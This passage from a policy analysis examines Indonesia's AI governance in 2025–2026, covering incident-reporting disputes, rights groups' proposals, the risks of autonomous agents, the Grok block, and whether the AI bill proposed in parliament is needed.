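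Incident reporting is the main disagreement. BSA argues that companies already report cybersecurity breaches and failures of critical infrastructure, such as a security incident at a dam that uses AI, so a separate system for AI would duplicate their work. That is persuasive for hacked systems, but existing incident reports would probably not cover a biased loan decision, which is neither a cyberattack nor a data leak. As a fallback, BSA proposed limiting reports to high-risk systems that cause significant physical damage, safety risks or injury, which would also exclude biased loan decisions.

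American companies were still pressing the government in June 2026. The headline of Juwita's article refers to pressure from "US Big Tech", and its keywords name Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Juwita describes the drafts as setting broad principles while seeking investment in talent and infrastructure. BSA's filing is weak evidence of what the companies wanted by then, because it was filed ten months earlier and Meta and Google are not among BSA's listed members.

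Hammam Riza, chair of the Indonesian AI industry and research body KORIKA, also urged caution, saying in September 2025, "We should not be in a hurry to talk about hard law." According to VOI, he wanted the government to make fuller use of existing rules before creating new sanctions. The January draft is consistent with his advice on penalties. But his approach depends on existing laws working well, and the PDP Law's missing supervisory body is a serious weakness.

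### What rights groups want

Before Komdigi published the guideline concept, Indonesian rights groups asked for stronger rules. *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* (Pamungkas, Kristin and Desyana, 2025) recommended combining binding regulation with voluntary self-assessment and a way for people to get redress. Contributors included ELSAM, a human rights research and advocacy organisation, and SAFEnet, a digital rights network. The paper gives examples of harm to Indonesian workers, including women who worked through apps and had their accounts suspended after biometric systems failed to recognise them properly.

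SAFEnet also took part in the drafting, along with EngageMedia and ICT Watch, through the task force's groups on ethics, policy, talent, and infrastructure and data. The January draft meets the groups' request for binding rules and self-assessment but is weaker on redress.

Komdigi has begun drafting an implementing rule on incident reports, although the ethics regulation itself is unsigned. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., September 2026) quotes several of the draft rule's clauses. Under these clauses, "users" could complain to a director general at the ministry or directly to the company, giving their identity, a description and supporting evidence.

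The problem is the definition of a user, which covers people who use an AI system directly through an interface or an AI-based service. Someone who applies for a loan in a banking app may qualify, but someone who applies at a branch, where an employee runs the model, may not, although the harm is the same. Ramzy M., writing for SAFEnet with contributors from other organisations, wants anyone directly or indirectly affected to be able to report an incident. This is the most useful of the proposed changes because people often have no contact with the systems that make decisions about them.

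The paper also proposes a right to human review of important decisions, including those on access to financial services. A company would have 14 days to give the result of the review in writing, with reasons. It would have to acknowledge an incident report within 24 hours and normally resolve it within 30 days. For serious incidents, it would have to notify the ministry within three days without waiting for a complaint. If a report proved correct, the company would have 90 days to fix the system and restore the affected person's position. People could also sue without first using the complaints system.

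To make investigations possible, companies would have to keep records for at least five years, including the system's inputs and outputs, the model version and the identity of whoever supervised it. Existing rules on electronic transactions already require audit trails for "electronic agents", and Gunadi and colleagues think AI arguably falls into that category. But five years of inputs would include a great deal of personal data, which creates a privacy risk. A shorter period for low-risk systems would be easier to justify.

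The groups cite an EngageMedia monitoring project that has recorded at least 123 incidents since 2022 in which AI may have played a part, affecting 162 people. The project can count only the cases it learns of, so its figures support the case for better reporting more than they measure the scale of harm. Where an AI incident is also a cyber incident, the paper proposes that companies file both reports, which is the duplication BSA wanted to avoid. A single form shared between authorities would meet much of the industry's concern and still let affected people complain.

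### Autonomous systems

In August 2026, Nezar described the coming rules as a response to AI agents, which can make transactions and operate other systems with little human involvement. Once an agent has acted, he said, a mistake is "no longer a typo you can edit". *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reports that systems affecting the public will need meaningful human oversight and explainable, auditable algorithms. High-risk systems will need risk assessments from the design stage, disclosures about the model, notices to users and labels on AI-generated content.

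The published accounts of the January draft mention neither a general labelling duty nor formal audits, and Gunadi and colleagues thought a requirement for such audits unlikely. So Nezar may have been describing a later version, or rules still to come for particular sectors. According to MoFo, online sellers already have a labelling duty under a trade ministry regulation, which since June 2026 has required them to tell consumers when they use AI to generate or recommend goods and services.

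The January draft's risk levels also fit agents poorly. They depend on the data a system uses and the harm it may cause, but the published definitions do not mention how independently it acts. A bank's payment agent would probably be high risk anyway because it handles financial data. An office assistant with access to many other systems might look low risk until it made a damaging mistake. Adding autonomy to the criteria in Article 7 would address this more directly than a general requirement for human oversight, which is hard to meet when an agent acts faster than anyone can review its actions.

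Nezar also said that extra safeguards were being prepared for healthcare and financial services. In November, Prayoga (2026) reported in *Komdigi Siapkan Pengawasan Digital Berbasis Risiko, Keuangan hingga Kesehatan jadi Prioritas* that Komdigi was preparing to supervise digital technology according to the risk in each sector, with finance and health among the priorities. Banks may therefore face detailed requirements for their credit models before most other businesses do.

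## Does Indonesia need a dedicated AI law?

All sides accept that Indonesia needs some AI rules, but they disagree about what legal form they should take. Nezar Patria relies on existing laws for now and wants to avoid heavy new duties. Meutya Hafid wants a presidential regulation, with more detailed sector rules under it. Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of Commission I, which covers communications in the House of Representatives (DPR), wants a law.

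Indonesia could do all three in turn. The DPR has begun to plan a bill, while Komdigi's drafts are still unsigned. The choice still matters to people harmed by AI, because only a law can create new penalties.

### Relying on existing laws

In his October 2026 statement on finance and healthcare, Nezar said, "What we need right now is to foster innovation," while also addressing the risks, according to Antara News. The ITE Law and the PDP Law already apply to AI, and neither depends on a definition of AI that could soon be out of date. The ITE Law also obliges operators to keep their electronic systems reliable and secure, as Budiman explains in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a January 2026 paper from the DPR's research centre. Regulators can add what their own sectors need, as OJK has done for banks.

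Ismail Fahmi, founder of the technology company Drone Emprit, favours regulation but shares the concern about burdens. RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026) reports his view that the government should not impose ethical reporting and risk assessments uniformly, because they could hold back start-ups and local innovators. A company with five employees would have to take someone off product development to do this work, while a large bank already has staff for it.

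The existing laws are a poor fit for some of Nezar's own examples. He warned that AI could misdiagnose patients as well as expose their data. If a hospital used AI to read scans and the system missed a tumour, the PDP Law might not help the patient. It would apply if the hospital leaked the scan, but a missed diagnosis may involve no misuse of data. The patient would have to work out whether to blame the doctor who trusted the result, the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it, which may be abroad.

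Mohammad Ridwan Effendi of the Bandung Institute of Technology describes this as a gap in accountability. He told RRI that current law recognises only the responsibility of individuals and institutions, so it is unclear what happens when an AI system makes the decision. He wants "a clear party accountable for its impact" and does not propose making the system itself liable. The law already recognises the doctor, the hospital and the developer, but it has no rule for dividing responsibility among them. Effendi thinks clear legal boundaries would encourage innovation, and they would at least make it easier for a hospital to insure itself or negotiate with a supplier.

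### A presidential regulation first

In her June 2026 speech, Meutya described "a broad umbrella regulation", by which she meant the coming presidential regulation. The Antara News headline refers to "specific AI laws", but she was not asking parliament for a bill. Her position is therefore much closer to Nezar's than to Laksono's.

Budiman makes the fullest case for this approach. He argues that without a common direction, each sector may develop AI with its own standards, aims and ethical framework, and the resulting systems may not work together. For instance, if the health and social affairs ministries recorded the same family's details differently, an AI system built for one might be useless to the other. Overlapping rules would also leave companies and users unsure which ones applied.

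He therefore wants the roadmap to align how the government applies the ITE Law, the PDP Law and the Copyright Law, without replacing any of them. Fahmi similarly wants a "national coordination umbrella" that keeps ministries' policies consistent with one another and with data protection.

A presidential regulation would also give companies' duties a firmer basis. Budiman cites the 2023 ethics circular as the source of operators' obligation to be open about how they manage data, make automated decisions and reduce risks. That circular is only guidance, but the draft ethics regulation would be binding.

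A presidential regulation should also be quicker than a law, but Komdigi's missed deadlines have used up much of that advantage.

In his paper for Commission I, Budiman urged the commission to press the government to create an adaptive framework for AI, but he did not recommend that it write its own bill. The commission proposed one ten months later.

### The copyright gap

Budiman also identifies what he calls a potential legal vacuum, which his preferred instrument cannot fill. The Copyright Law of 2014 does not expressly settle who owns an AI-generated work, how far the law protects it or who is legally responsible for it. A studio that generates a cartoon character with AI, for example, cannot be sure of its right to stop a competitor from copying the character.

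Budiman hopes the roadmap will bridge the different laws. A presidential regulation could help ministries apply the Copyright Law consistently, but it ranks below that law, so only Parliament can change the rules on who owns a work.

This is a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for a separate AI law. Parliament could fill the gap by revising the Copyright Law. A bill under discussion in October 2026 would cover AI works and digital platforms, according to *RUU Hak Cipta Dibahas, Karya AI hingga Platform Digital Bakal Diatur* (2026). The Copyright Law also suits the rule better, since ownership of AI-generated works has to fit the existing rules on authors and licences.

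The other problems that critics raise also need different remedies:

| Problem | Possible remedy | Is an AI law necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries may write conflicting AI rules | Presidential regulation | No |
| Ownership of AI-generated works is unclear | Revised Copyright Law | No |
| The PDP Law had no supervisory body as of October 2025 | Government action under the PDP Law | No |
| Start-ups and universities need a safe place to test AI | A publicly funded laboratory | No |
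| Responsibility for an AI system's decisions is unclear | Legislation on liability | Probably |
| A system breaks the ethics rules but no existing law | New penalties | Yes, unless parliament amends several other laws |

Onno W. Purbo, an information technology expert, proposed the testing laboratory. He also wants regulations to enforce open standards, interoperability and data portability, so that Indonesia does not depend on single suppliers or on systems that nobody can inspect. The government could demand much of this in its own contracts without a new law. Imposing it on every private company would be a much larger step, for which a law would be a safer basis.

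### What a law could add

The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that "relying solely on executive orders and administrative decrees is fundamentally insufficient." The last two rows of the table support that view. If a bank's biased model rejected a loan applicant, for example, a law could impose a fine and give the applicant compensation.

An AI law could also settle who has to prove what. In the hospital example, the patient does not have the system's records and probably could not interpret them. A law could require the hospital and the developer to produce the records, or presume they were at fault if they kept none. Rights groups have asked for long retention of records, human review and a right to sue. Komdigi could put some of this in an implementing rule, but the changes to court procedure would need a law.

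The PDP Law still lacks a supervisory body and finished implementing regulations, which shows how little a statute may achieve at first. An AI law would probably also need a supervisory body and implementing regulations. If the government did not provide money and staff for them, no official would be ready to impose the law's new penalties on companies. Completing the data protection system first would help many of the same people, and the government already has the legal authority to do it.

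A law is also harder to correct than a regulation. Nezar shortened the roadmap because AI changes so quickly, and his reasoning applies even more to a law, which only parliament can amend. But the basic questions of liability, penalties and compensation change more slowly than the technology. Parliament could settle those in a short law and leave the list of high-risk uses to regulations that the government can update. That seems better than either a long AI code or a presidential regulation alone.

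Laksono argues mainly from urgency and the example of other countries. He called for specific AI rules in 2025, according to Budiman, and in November 2026 he told the DPR's Legislation Body that Indonesia was falling behind. Putra reports his claim that Malaysia and Singapore already have detailed legal frameworks for AI, and that Europe and the United States have gone further.

Laksono's quoted remarks do not name any Malaysian or Singaporean statute. Putra's summary uses the term "payung hukum", or legal umbrella, which is too broad to show that either country has one, since Meutya also uses "umbrella" to describe a presidential regulation. The comparison would support a dedicated law only if the neighbours had chosen statutes and those statutes were working well. The European Union is a clearer example for Laksono because it has a general AI law. But Onno warns against copying foreign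 models, and European rules depend on regulators with more staff and experience than Indonesia's unfinished data protection system can offer.

### The Grok case

In January 2026 Komdigi temporarily blocked Grok, the AI chatbot available on the social network X. Budiman says people had misused it to produce and distribute pornographic content, and cites the case as an example of the problems the government should anticipate.

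Komdigi acted without an AI law and before President Prabowo had signed either of the new regulations. The government had also blocked World App in 2025 over its collection of biometric data. The two cases support Nezar's position because they show that existing powers are enough to stop a service when officials think the harm is serious, and Budiman notes that the ITE Law provides a basis for controlling digital content.

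But cutting off a whole service also affects people who use it lawfully, and editing images is a common use of AI. In a Dataloka survey that Budiman cites, 44.8 percent of respondents used AI to edit photos or videos. Cutting off the service can prevent some new images, but it does not delete those that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, or compensate the people shown in them.

An AI law could require the provider of an image generator to test, before release, whether the system will make sexual images of a real person on request, and to prevent it from doing so. The draft ethics regulation might already require something similar, because it requires safeguards and treats systems that significantly affect people's rights as high risk. A law would therefore mainly add fines, a deadline for removing images and a right to compensation.

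Those additions would matter most to victims, but they would be hard to enforce against a foreign company with few assets in Indonesia. Such a company may care more about losing access to Indonesian users than about a fine, and the government can already threaten to block it. In such cases, the strongest reason for a law is to give victims something that blocking the company cannot.

### The bill in parliament

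Commission I proposed its AI bill on 17 November 2026 for the national legislation programme (Prolegnas), the list of bills that parliament and the government plan to take up. Prolegnas has a medium-term list, currently for 2025–2029, and a shorter annual priority list. Laksono asked for a place on the annual list but said the medium-term list would be acceptable.

Laksono considers an AI law an urgent need, but his commission left it to the Legislation Body to decide how urgent the bill was. The commission was still working on bills about cyber security and broadcasting.

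Bob Hasan, who chairs the Legislation Body, said the main condition for putting the bill on the short-term list was an academic draft, the study that explains why a law is necessary and what it should contain. Without one, he said, the bill would go on the medium-term list.

On 25 November the Legislation Body and the government agreed on 62 priority bills for 2027. The DPR had proposed 45 of them, the government 15 and the Regional Representative Council two (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya*). The medium-term list then contained 210 bills (Asmaaysi, 2026, *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027*).

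The full DPR approved both lists on 8 December, after the Legislation Body had raised the priority list to 64 bills and the medium-term list to 211. *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas* (Faisol, 2026) puts the AI bill first among six DPR proposals for the medium-term list. The two late additions to the priority list concern human trafficking and disability.

It is unclear whether the AI bill is also a priority for 2027. *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (Anugrahadi, 2026) includes AI among the priority bills in its headline. A bill can be on both the medium-term and priority lists, as an amendment to the Aviation Law is. But Faisol groups the DPR's priority bills by commission, and those under Commission I deal with defence resources, broadcasting and elections. The headline probably combines the two lists that the DPR approved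 that day. If the academic draft was not ready, a place on only the medium-term list would also fit Bob Hasan's condition.

Many bills on that list will probably not pass. The DPR passed 181 laws between 2020 and 2024, but 71 came through a separate "open" list, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Indonesian Legislative Body's Performance Needs Strengthening*. The open list is for matters such as treaties and state budgets. The other 110 laws came from Prolegnas, about half the number of bills now on the medium-term list, and nearly two years of the current period are already over.

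The DPR can still move the AI bill up, as December's decision was already the sixth change to the 2025–2029 programme. A finished academic draft would remove Bob Hasan's stated objection. Until then, parliament may address some AI issues through other bills. The copyright bill could settle who owns AI-generated works, and the government's proposals for 2027 include a cyber security bill that could deal with attacks by AI agents.
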